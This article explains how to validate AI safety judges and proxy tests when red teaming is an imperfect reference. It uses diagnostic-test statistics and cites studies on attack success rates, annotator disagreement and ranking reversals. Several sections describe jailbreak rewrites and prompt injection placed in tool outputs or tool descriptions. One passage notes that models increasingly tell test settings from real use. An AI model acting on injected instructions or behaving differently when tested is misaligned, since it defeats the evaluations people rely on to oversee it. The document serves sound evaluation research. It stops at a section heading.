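# Validating AI safety evaluators when red teaming is an imperfect reference standard

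## What it means to validate a safety evaluator

A safety evaluator is any procedure people use to judge whether an AI model, or a single response from one, is safe. Some evaluators are programs that read one answer from a chatbot and label it harmful or harmless. Others are short sets of test questions that replace a longer and more expensive investigation. Validating an evaluator means finding out how often its verdicts are right, which requires a reference to compare them with. Researchers usually use the results of red teaming, a deliberate search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. Red teaming also produces errors, and these cause most of the difficulty in validating evaluators.

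Companies base release decisions partly on safety tests. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, after the model fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards in internal testing. An evaluator's errors can keep a safe model off the market or let a harmful one out.

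### From a red-team exercise to a number

Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot and wants to test its safety. The chatbot is called the target model. A red team writes 200 harmful goals, each a request the chatbot should refuse, and tries to get it to comply with each one. To avoid having people read every transcript, the company uses a judge, an evaluator that labels a single response as harmful or not. A judge is usually a language model or a smaller classifier. According to the judge's labels, the red team succeeds on 24 of the 200 goals, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 12%.

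Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter that treats red teaming as a measurement problem, defines the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of attack goals met. The name is a little misleading because it suggests the share of attacks that work. A team that fails 49 times on a goal and succeeds on the fiftieth try may count that goal as met, so the ASR depends on how many tries the team allows itself.

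That 12% could be wrong for two reasons. The judge may have mislabelled some responses, in either direction, and a more skilled or more patient red team might have reached some of the 176 goals that this one did not.

Now suppose the company updates the chatbot every month and can't afford a full red-teaming exercise each time. It builds a proxy, a cheap test to use in place of full red teaming, such as a fixed list of prompts that takes ten minutes to run. The obvious way to check whether passing the proxy means anything is to run the proxy and the red team on the same models and see whether the results match, just as one would check the judge by comparing its labels with labels someone assigned more carefully. Neither check can be more reliable than the red-team results or labels it uses for comparison.

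### The two-by-two table, with a perfect reference

It helps to begin with a comparison that has no such problem. Imagine that the company can learn, without any error, whether each of 10,000 responses is truly unsafe. It runs the judge on all of them and counts (the numbers are invented):

| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the response | 1,800 | 400 | 2,200 |
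| Judge passes the response | 200 | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe cases that the test flags: 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of truly safe cases that the test passes: 7,600 out of 8,000, or 95%.
- Prevalence is the share of all cases that are truly unsafe: 2,000 out of 10,000, or 20%.
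- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly unsafe: 1,800 out of 2,200, or about 82%.

Sensitivity and specificity each stay inside one column, so they don't depend on how many unsafe cases happen to be in the pile. Precision mixes the two columns, so it does. Take the same judge and give it 10,000 responses of which only 100 are unsafe. It flags 90 of those. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 495. Precision is now 90 out of 585, or about 15%. At a prevalence of one in a thousand it would be below 2%. In general:

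precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Nothing about the judge has changed. A developer who validates a judge on transcripts from a red-team exercise, where unsafe responses are common, and then runs it on ordinary traffic, where they are rare, should expect most of its alarms to be false. (A pass becomes more trustworthy at the same time, at 99.9% truly safe against 97.4% before. But that is hardly to the judge's credit, since 99% of the responses were safe before it looked at any of them.)

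Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, would hide this. When 1% of responses are unsafe, a judge that passes every response is 99% accurate but has a sensitivity of zero. The judge in the example is far more useful, even though it is only about 95% accurate.

The same arithmetic applies to the ASR. If the red team collects one response for each goal, the measured ASR is the share of responses that the judge flags, and Stanford AIMS Lab gives its expected value as sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate). With the judge above, a true rate of 20% comes out as 22%, which is tolerable, but a true rate of 1% comes out as 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate. A true rate of 80% comes out too low, at 73%. The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel only at a true rate of one third, so the same judge can make a very safe model look worse than it is and a very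 unsafe one look better.

All of this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. Specificity may differ between models, because some refuse at length and others in a few words, and a judge may raise more false alarms on one style than the other.

The test set also needs cases in both columns of the table. If it contains only harmful requests, a model can score well by refusing everything on a sensitive subject, including legitimate questions. The Stanford chapter therefore calls for including harmless requests to catch inappropriate refusals, and compares this with measuring a diagnostic test's specificity as well as its sensitivity.

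### Why red teaming is the reference, and why it is not gold

Medical researchers use different terms for the perfect comparison described above and the comparisons available in practice. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses "reference standard" for the benchmark against which researchers score a new test, normally the best test currently available for the same condition. A gold standard is a reference standard with 100% sensitivity and 100% specificity, and very few reference standards qualify.

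Red teaming serves as the reference because it tests for unsafe behaviour directly and is effective at finding it. A successful red-team attempt produces the behaviour itself, in a transcript that other people can read, whereas a proxy measures something that should accompany the behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment and reports that human experts and attack programs can consistently elicit harmful behaviour from the most advanced systems.

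But a red team's success is stronger evidence than its failure. If the team obtains dangerous help, the model can give such help, assuming the judge read the response correctly and leaving aside disputes over what counts as harmful. A failed attempt shows only that this team found nothing with these methods in the time it had. In the table's terms, red teaming can have high specificity but unknown sensitivity. The Singapore document acknowledges that red teams sometimes fail to identify vulnerabilities.

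The failures a red team misses depend on how it spends its time. The Stanford chapter compares two ways to spend fifty hours: fifty testers each spend an hour across many kinds of attack, or five experts each spend ten hours on a single kind. The broad plan covers more of the ways a model can fail, while the deep plan finds failures that only a determined attacker would reach. Neither is better in general. A company could therefore validate the same proxy on the same target model and get different answers from the two plans.

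Real exercises vary in more than this. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), an early survey of the practice, noted that each exercise it examined covered only a limited set of vulnerabilities. It found no common protocol for reporting results, and a number of the case studies did not fully report their findings or costs. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, cited research showing that industry practice differs in several ways, including the setting of the exercise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that many red-team campaigns are conducted in private and leave only a terse summary, so there is little or no chance of reproducing them. That is a serious defect in a reference standard, because a reader who cannot repeat the exercise cannot learn how much its result would change on a second run.

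Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second edition of the international report that models have become more likely to distinguish test settings from real use, so testing before release could miss dangerous capabilities. This applies to red teaming too, and more hours of searching may not help much if the model behaves differently during the search. They add that no testing before release can anticipate every future failure, given how many uses a general-purpose model has, and cite research in which simple rewordings of harmful requests got past a model's safety training.

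### When two tests make the same mistakes

A second reference can help when one imperfect reference is not enough. How much it helps depends on whether the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that among cases with the same true state, one test's errors don't help predict the other's.

Suppose two judges each catch 80 of 100 truly unsafe responses, and a combined rule flags a response when either judge flags it. If the judges' errors are independent, the second judge catches 80% of the 20 responses the first missed, which is 16, so the combined rule catches 96. If both judges miss the same 20, perhaps because those responses are in a language neither handles well, the combined rule catches only 80. Each judge has a sensitivity of 80% in both cases, so evaluating them separately would not reveal the difference.

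The independence is conditional on whether a response is actually safe. Across a mix of safe and unsafe responses, the verdicts of two decent judges will be correlated even if their errors are independent, because both tend to match the truth. The verdicts must therefore be independent within the unsafe responses and also within the safe ones, where the errors are false alarms.

*Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of laboratory culture and PCR (a method that detects genetic material). The techniques differ, but both look for the infecting organism itself, so an infected patient who is positive on one is likely to be positive on the other. The paper recommends combining tests that work on different biological principles, such as one that looks for the organism and one that looks for the body's antibodies.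 Similarly, a proxy and a red-team program that draw on the same collection of known attacks would both tend to miss whatever the collection lacks, which would make the proxy look more accurate than it is.

### What medicine did about it

Doctors faced the problem of an imperfect reference long before AI developers did. Lim and colleagues mention malaria, where the usual reference is an expert with a microscope whose accuracy is generally unknown, and cancer, where the reference is a biopsy, which doctors take only when they already strongly suspect the disease. Latent tuberculosis has no gold standard.

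Treating an imperfect reference standard as perfect can lead researchers to reject a useful test. Culture was the standard test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. Measured against culture, an antibody test called ELISA had a specificity of only 73.1%, and researchers discarded it. When Lim and colleagues stopped assuming that culture was perfect, they estimated that it detected only about 62% of cases and that ELISA's specificity was about 95%. Many of ELISA's apparent false positives were probably infected patients whom culture had missed.

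Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reviewed 209 articles on statistical methods for such situations and sorted the methods into four groups. The last column of the table below gives illustrative counterparts from AI safety.

| Situation | What the methods do | Counterpart in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gold standard: it exists, but only some cases receive it | Adjust for the unchecked cases, or check them with a lesser test (51 methods) | Experts carefully read only a sample of the responses that a judge has labelled |
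| Imperfect reference with known error rates | Correct the new test's measured sensitivity and specificity by algebra (7 methods) | Earlier work has established how often a red team misses |
| Several imperfect references | Combine them by a fixed rule, an expert panel or a statistical model (4 methods) | Red-team results, human labels and other judges cover the same responses |
| Other designs | Measure agreement between tests, or try the test on cases of known status | Developers run a judge on responses whose status they established beforehand |

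The methods in the top row, for a missing gold standard, assume that the truth can be established with enough effort. That may be close enough to right for a single response, if careful experts can read it and agree. The danger then is verification bias, the distortion that arises when the evaluator's own verdict determines which cases get checked. If experts read only the responses the evaluator flags, they never count the harmful ones it misses. The assumption fails for a whole model, because no finite search can establish that no harmful input exists, so validation has to rely on the methods in the other three rows. The statistical models in the third row include latent class analysis, which infers the unobserved true state from the pattern of agreement among several tests.

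Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found published clinical applications for only a small number of these methods. They suggest that the methods are too complex, or that the mathematicians who devise them and the clinicians who might use them read different journals. The easiest method to use is the study of agreement, which reports how often two tests give the same result. The reviewers would use it only for exploration, alongside a stronger method. Two tests can agree because they make the same mistakes. The two judges with the shared blind spot agree on all 100 of those unsafe responses, and they are wrong about 20 of them. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 68, but together they would catch far more.

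## Defining what counts as unsafe

To measure a judge's sensitivity, a developer has to count the truly unsafe cases, which requires a definition of "unsafe". The definition also has to specify what kind of thing it applies to. "This chatbot is unsafe on bomb-making" could mean that one of its answers contained usable instructions, that a determined person could get such instructions out of it, or that it resists attacks less well than other chatbots. These claims need different evidence, and a test can be accurate for one and poor for another.

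### Responses, behaviours and whole models

The smallest unit is a single response, which is what judges label. A response is a positive case if it meets the chosen criterion of harm, and a reader who has both the request and the response usually has most of the information needed to decide.

Red teams usually want to know whether anyone can get a particular model to produce a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a nerve agent. The unit is then a pair of one target model and one behaviour, and the pair is positive if an attacker can elicit the behaviour under stated conditions. The definition has to include these conditions because chatbots normally pick their words partly at random. With unlimited tries, even a well-behaved model might eventually produce almost anything, and nearly every pair would be positive. If the definition limits the attacker to typing prompts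 and to 100 tries, the answer can differ between models.

For a whole model, robustness is a matter of degree. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, measured it as the loss of safety under attack. They gave eight models 264 harmful requests, first in plain form and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to get past a model's safeguards. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, an increase of about 7.6 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap.

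The gap and the unsafe rate can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A goes from 2% unsafe responses to 12% under attack, and model B from 20% to 22% (invented numbers). B has the smaller gap but gives more unsafe responses in both conditions. In the actual results, three of the larger models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses to jailbreaks than to plain requests. That might be real robustness, but Maple and colleagues also suggest that the models may have failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it requested. Classifying whole models as "safe" or "unsafe" therefore requires choosing a score and then a threshold on it, and neither choice is obvious.

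Many benchmarks make these choices without much argument. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, so most of the others can count a rude joke and a working weapon design as one failure each. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues also object that these tests measure resistance to specific prompts but are reported in language that suggests general safety.

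### Why one success settles more than many failures

To say that a model-behaviour pair is positive is to say that something exists, namely an attack within the stated conditions that works. One verified success proves it. A failed search doesn't prove the opposite, and a little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from failure can be. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

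1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If *p* is 1%, 392 tries will produce at least one success about 98% of the time. That drops to about a third of the time if *p* is 0.1%, and to about 5% with only 50 tries at that rate.

After *K* failures in a row, the same formula gives an upper bound on *p* of roughly 3/*K*, with 95% confidence. A hundred failures therefore leave open a success rate of almost 3%, which would mean nearly 30,000 harmful answers over a million similar requests. The bound covers only more tries of the same kind, because a different kind of attack has its own *p*, which the hundred failures don't measure. An accurate report of a negative result for a pair is "not found under these conditions", with the conditions written down.

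The word "verified" is important too. Suppose a judge has a specificity of 95% on single responses, and a red team makes 50 tries against a pair that is truly negative. If the judge's false alarms are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of the 50 responses is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A judge that looks respectable on responses would then be nearly useless for deciding about pairs, unless a person reads what it flags. (False alarms on one request probably aren't independent, so 92% is likely too high, but the direction is right.)

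### The quantity sought and the rate observed

One success proves that a behaviour is possible, not that it is common. Developers who want to compare models usually turn to the attack success rate, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when two such rates can be meaningfully compared. They think that researchers often compute a rate before deciding what it is a rate of. Their remedy is to write down a "probabilistic threat model" with these parts:

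- **The success criterion** specifies which responses to a given request count as undesirable. It stands for the verdict that an ideal expert would reach, which nobody running the test can observe directly.
- **The goal distribution** is the population of harmful requests that the test is supposed to represent.
- **The conditions** cover the attacker's constraints, resources and information.

The tester also needs a rule for turning several tries into one verdict per goal, since the ASR depends on how many tries count.

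Together these define the quantity sought, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. In the simplest case, with one response per goal,

α = the probability that *s*(*R*, *P*) = 1

where *P* is a request drawn from the goal distribution, *R* is the model's response to it, and *s* is the success criterion, which equals 1 for an undesirable response and 0 otherwise. The rate observed is

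ASR = (1/*n*) × the sum of *J*(*R*, *P*) over *n* requests

The ASR uses a real judge *J* in place of the ideal criterion *s*, and a finite list of *n* prompts in place of the whole population. It estimates α well only if both substitutions are good.

A comparison can fail because it measures two different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues give a medical parallel: if a trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, nobody would accept the result, and enrolling more patients wouldn't help. A similar problem arises when researchers rank categories of harm by attack success rate (ASR). Prompts about crime may be harder to get an answer to than prompts about adult content, so a difference in ASR may not reflect a difference in the model's weaknesses.

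A comparison can also fail when it uses the same quantity for both models but measures it inaccurately. In one of their examples, two models have the same true success probability of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected ASRs still differ, at 46% and 60%, because the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first model, and 90% and 70% on the second. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) adopts this distinction, treating the number of tries as part of what is being measured and the judge's errors as a matter of accuracy.

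A proxy that runs each prompt once and a red team that tries each goal fifty times may disagree about many models even when both measure accurately. Counting those disagreements as the proxy's errors during validation would confuse the chance that a single attempt succeeds with the chance that at least one of fifty does.

### Harmful prompts that weren't harmful

The choice of prompts can be flawed before anyone attacks a model. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large jailbreak evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues, which used 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 kinds of conduct that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Without any jailbreak, the success rate ranged from 31% to 52% depending on the model, and reached 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the prompts were not harmful. For example, one of the adult-content prompts asked for tips on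 using adult dating apps.

For the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues compared all ten prompts with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have violated the policy for one prompt and clearly not for two. The other seven were borderline. The clear case was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-written messages, which Llama 3 refused. The phrase "Can you" was a recurring problem because a model may reasonably take it as a question about its abilities. Vagueness was another. For example, the policy named campaign materials aimed at specific demographics, but one prompt asked only for persuasive phone scripts, and Llama 3 replied with a bland template.

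Chu and colleagues reported a success rate of over 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's prohibition. The audit makes that figure very hard to interpret. Although it covers only ten prompts in detail and "borderline" is a judgement call, a category in which one prompt in ten is clearly harmful can't support a claim about how often models break the rule.

Prompts like these also distort the validation of a judge. If the reference counts every compliant answer as a successful attack, a judge that correctly passes a harmless answer about dating apps is scored as missing an attack, which lowers its measured sensitivity.

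### Eight evaluators on the same responses

Even with sound prompts, red teaming needs a criterion for success. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, examined where researchers get theirs. They searched the main venues in language processing, machine learning and human-computer interaction, screened 433 papers, and kept 76 that red-team language models or agents. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate (ASR). Only five wrote their own definition of harm, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left the definition to the judge model, and 23 gave none (some papers fall into more than one group). In most of the papers, an inherited dataset, classifier or judge prompt determined what counted as a success.

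That would be harmless if the inherited criteria agreed. Wan and colleagues tested whether they do by applying different evaluators to the same responses. They ran two kinds of attack on two older Meta models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same 520 harmful requests each time, which gave 2,080 responses. The first author then labelled the 1,040 responses from one attack, an automated search for prompt wording that gets past refusals. The table gives the ASR for those 1,040 responses under each evaluator. Kappa measures agreement with the human labels beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

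| Evaluator | ASR, Llama-2 | ASR, Llama-3 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 |
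| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes/no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 |

The rates run from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama-2 looks more vulnerable than Llama-3 under the HarmBench classifier, but less vulnerable under OpenAI Moderation. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The human labels show little difference between the models, and their rates are also within one percentage point of each other under the other six evaluators. Two papers using different evaluators could therefore have reported opposite rankings, but the one significant difference probably doesn't reflect a real difference between the models.

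The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had labelled as successes, and 14 of those answered requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator had not counted, and the search for refusal phrases identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The moderation tool receives the response without the request, and it apparently flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. Flagging a refusal is an error, but the tool has no category for misinformation, so when it passes a fake news story it is applying a different definition of harm.

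Wan and colleagues separate two questions an evaluator might answer: whether the model complied with the request, and whether its response could hurt anyone. In one case, a model answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and the yes/no judge with stated criteria treated it as parody. The annotator's rule depended on severity. For weapons or hacking, a response counted as unsafe if it offered steps towards the goal, even steps that wouldn't work. For fake news or insults, it had to be plausibly harmful, so obvious jokes didn't count.

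Overall agreement is misleading here. The eight evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly always because the attack had plainly failed. The 112 responses on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the annotator labelled as successes, so the choice of definition affected most of the cases that determine sensitivity.

Scoring rules added more variation. The same GPT-4o ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, gave an ASR of 4.6% when a rating of 3 or higher counted as success and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

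The main weakness of the comparison is that one person produced all the human labels. That person wrote the criterion after labelling a pilot set and fixed it before labelling the 1,040 responses, which is good practice, but another annotator could have drawn the line elsewhere. A kappa of 0.81 means close agreement with this annotator under this rule. Wan and colleagues accordingly treat the labels as one explicit reference, not as the truth. Neither the variation among the evaluators nor the reversal depends on the labels, though. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six widely used evaluators on two human-labelled datasets, likewise notes that the evaluators' designers started from different definitions of a successful jailbreak.

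### When two labels are both defensible

More annotators would help with one person's quirks, but not where the criterion itself allows two answers. Suppose annotators must label a response harmful if it gives meaningful help with a crime, and the response explains in general terms how burglars choose houses. A careful annotator may think both labels are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It can come from missing context or an incomplete definition of the property being rated. Unlike ordinary disagreement, it can occur within a single person.

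Most labelling projects make annotators pick one label even when several seem reasonable, which loses information. Suppose 60% of annotators choose "harmful". Perhaps those 60% are sure that the label is right, and the other 40% would reject it. Or perhaps only 20% are sure, and the other 80% find both labels reasonable and split evenly between them, so nobody would reject "harmful". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model of how people rate, researchers can recover what annotators find reasonable from forced choices only if the task tells annotators what to do when several labels fit.

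Forcing annotators and judges to choose a single label can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. For example, a developer might test two judges on 100 responses, of which 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably be labeled safe or unsafe. When forced to choose, the human annotators label all 30 safe. Judge A matches the humans on the 70 clear responses and accepts both labels for the other 30, but labels those 30 unsafe when forced to choose. Judge B also accepts both labels for the 30 and labels them safe when forced to choose, but it gets 10 of the clear responses wrong. Forced-choice agreement with the humans is 70% for A and 90% for B, so the developer picks B. If the developer had asked the humans and both judges for every label they considered reasonable, A would have scored 100% and B 90%.

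Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with eight commercial language models as judges and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. On the toxicity task, the best judge ranked seventh out of eight under forced choice. The judge that ranked first was 30% less consistent with human decisions than the best judge.

These figures depend on an assumption about the human raters, because the existing datasets recorded only their forced choices and not every label they would have found reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues assumed a rate at which raters who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the range they had estimated for the judges. When the assumed rate was low, the best of the forced-choice measures did almost as well as their own method, and the gap widened once the rate reached about 20% to 30%. The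 mechanism is convincing, but the size of the effect for judges of red-team transcripts is unknown because nobody knows how often annotators of such transcripts see two defensible labels.

Guerdan and colleagues prefer the simple fix of adding a "maybe" option and telling annotators to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. The developer can then decide how to count the uncertain cases, perhaps as harmful for a children's content filter but not for a study of serious misuse. Calculating sensitivity and specificity both ways would show whether the choice matters. For data that already exist, they found that collecting both kinds of rating on a subset of about 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

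### How far a written criterion helps

Annotators may disagree largely because nobody has told them precisely what to look for. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records annotators' own beliefs, from prescriptive labelling, which has them apply one belief set out in written guidelines. Prescriptive labelling is the natural choice for validating an evaluator because it gives each response a status under the rule, so a verdict that departs from the rule is an error rather than another opinion. However, every error rate is then relative to the rule. A judge's sensitivity under OpenAI's usage policy may differ from its sensitivity under the MLCommons standard.

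The benchmark by Maple and colleagues applies a written standard that considers whether a response legitimises or enables harmful conduct, with separate thresholds for different hazards. They found more agreement among human raters than they had expected, but want to increase it in the next version. This result is encouraging, though showing that the standard was responsible would require a comparison with raters who worked without one.

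How much a better rule can achieve depends on why people disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) lists three causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for instance by labelling the user's request instead of the model's answer. The policy may be ambiguous; for instance, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote some. Annotators may also hold different values. Training and quality control address misunderstandings, and clearer wording addresses ambiguity, but neither removes a conflict of values. Oesterling and colleagues add that ambiguity is often hard to separate from differences in values, because clarifying a policy usually means taking a side.

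*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, illustrates the contrast between factual and evaluative labels. Its annotators agreed closely on which type of disability a prompt concerned, with a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on whether a response was harmful, with an average kappa of 0.31 and 143 of 525 cases disputed. When they rated how harmful the prompts were, each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. A more detailed rule might well have raised agreement, but whoever wrote it would have had to decide whose sense of harm to adopt.

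Annotators can also agree on a bad definition. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a criterion under which a response is undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Annotators could apply it with almost no disagreement, but it has nothing to do with safety. Defining harm as any failure to refuse is a more plausible version of the same mistake. That definition is easy to check, but it counts the pirate story as a successful attack.

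A written rule can't supply knowledge that the annotator lacks. Wan and colleagues found that an annotator with programming experience could tell whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country as plausible. They recommend reporting the annotators' relevant expertise along with the labels. When a rule depends on whether a chemical procedure would work, the annotator's knowledge of chemistry limits how accurate the reference labels can be.

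## How red-team rankings change with attack, judge and sampling

Even after a developer has settled what counts as unsafe, red-team results depend on which attacks the team uses, which judge reads the responses and how many tries count. This matters most when developers want to know which of two models is safer. They often check a cheap proxy by testing whether it ranks models in the same order as the red team. If two equally careful red-team exercises rank the models differently, no proxy can match both.

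A judge that adds ten points to every model's attack success rate (ASR) does not change their ranking. The ranking changes only when the choice of attack, judge or number of tries affects some models more than others, so separate evidence is needed to show that ASR levels are stable and that the ranking is stable.

### Counting reversed pairs

Researchers usually measure a change of order by looking at models two at a time. Six models make 15 pairs and 13 models make 78. A pair is reversed if one test finds the first model safer and another test finds the second model safer. Kendall's tau turns the count into a single number:

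tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Without ties, tau equals 1 − 2 × the share of reversed pairs. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With six models, one reversed pair gives a tau of 0.87 and two give 0.73. A high tau can therefore hide a reversal that matters, because reversing the two safest models lowers tau no more than reversing any other pair, and a customer may be choosing between those two.

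### The same attack in two places

In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) varied only where the text of an attack appeared. They tested 13 models working as agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. The attack was a prompt injection, which puts hostile instructions into material that the agent reads. They placed the same text either in a tool's output or in the tool's description, and kept the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success constant. They repeated this in four settings from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents.

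| Comparison | Reversed pairs (of 78) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tool output against tool description, all settings | 35 | 44.9% |
| Banking only | 43 | 55.1% |
| Slack only | 38 | 48.7% |
| Travel only | 30 | 38.5% |
| Workspace only | 45 | 57.7% |
| Tool output against the worse of the two, all settings | 15 | 19.2% |

A model's rank on one surface gave almost no information about its rank on the other. Overall, 44.9% of pairs reversed order (95% confidence interval 39.7% to 52.6%), close to the 50% expected on average if the two rankings were unrelated. This rate corresponds to a tau of about 0.10.

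Some individual changes were very large. Gemini-3-Flash had an average ASR of 8.8% when the text was in tool outputs and 74.6% when it was in tool descriptions. GPT-4.1 had a higher average ASR with tool outputs (54.9%) than with tool descriptions (6.8%). GPT-5.4 resisted all 403 attempts through tool outputs, which by the 3/*K* rule puts the ASR for such attempts below 1%, but its average ASR through tool descriptions was 29.4%.

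An attacker who can use either surface will choose the one that works better, so Sakib and colleagues also scored each model by the higher of its two rates. A ranking based only on tool outputs, the usual place to test, still ordered 19.2% of model pairs differently from this worst-case ranking. That is probably the fairer figure for judging a single-surface benchmark. It is lower partly because a model that is weaker on tool outputs has the same score in both rankings.

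The usual test missed more risk for some models than for others. The worst-case rate averaged 9.1 percentage points higher than the usual test's rate, but the median difference was only 1.4 points, and the average fell to 2.1 without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4. Most models were about as vulnerable as the usual test suggested, but the ranking still changed because small differences are enough to reverse the order of models with similar scores.

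Some of these reversals are probably noise. Each model's rate in each setting came from 25 to 144 attempts, and two equally safe models would swap places about half the time by luck. But luck can't explain a change of 66 points. A statistical model of all 6,830 attempts also fit much better when the effect of the surface could differ between AI models. The study covers only two surfaces and one main family of attack text. The attacker's goal affected models even more unevenly than the surface did, so a test with other goals might produce a different order.

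Comparisons of defences also depended on the attack route. On a smaller set of cases, repeating the user's request to the agent cut the attack success rate from 18.1% to 10.4% for attacks through tool outputs, but the rate rose slightly, from 51.1% to 54.6%, for attacks through tool descriptions. A developer who tested only tool outputs would have recorded only the improvement.

### When a different set of attacks leaves the order alone

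Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, found much more stability. They built ten mock applications, including a travel planner and a legal assistant, and recruited 947 people to attack them in an online game. The players produced 194,331 different attacks, and the researchers kept 210 strong ones. They ran each of these on 34 models, five times at each of three levels of defence, for a total of 3,150 scored responses per model.

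The researchers tested whether the ranking depended on the choice of attacks by changing the selection in several ways. They tripled the number of attacks, spread the selection evenly over the models that players had faced, and left out any attack first developed against the model being scored. The order mostly held, and leaving out those attacks did not change it. Scoring each application by its single most effective attack, instead of the average, also made little difference.

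The results probably differ from those of Sakib and colleagues mainly because the two teams varied different things. Bazinska and colleagues mostly drew new samples from the same pool of attacks, aimed at the same applications by the same routes, while Sakib and colleagues changed the route. A ranking can be very stable across new samples of the same kinds of attack and still change when the kinds change.

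Averaging also helps keep rankings stable. Bazinska and colleagues' score combines ten applications, some attacked through the chat window and others through documents, websites or tool descriptions. A model with one serious weakness loses points on some applications and gains them on others, so no single attack route decides its rank. Splitting the results by type of task did change the order of the models.

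The ranking held less well when they made bigger changes. They measured this with Spearman's rho, a correlation between two sets of ranks that, like tau, is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Rho was 0.75 when they moved the attacks to ten new scenarios, and it fell to 0.57 when a language model adapted those attacks back to the original scenarios, which weakened the attacks. They report that about 90% of random orders would score below 0.57. That percentage fits a ranking of about seven models much better than one of 34, so this check probably covered only a few models, which would make both correlations imprecise.

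To test whether its reference is stable, a team has to change what an attacker could change. Drawing a second sample from its own attack library is an easier test to pass.

### Twelve wordings of one judge's instructions

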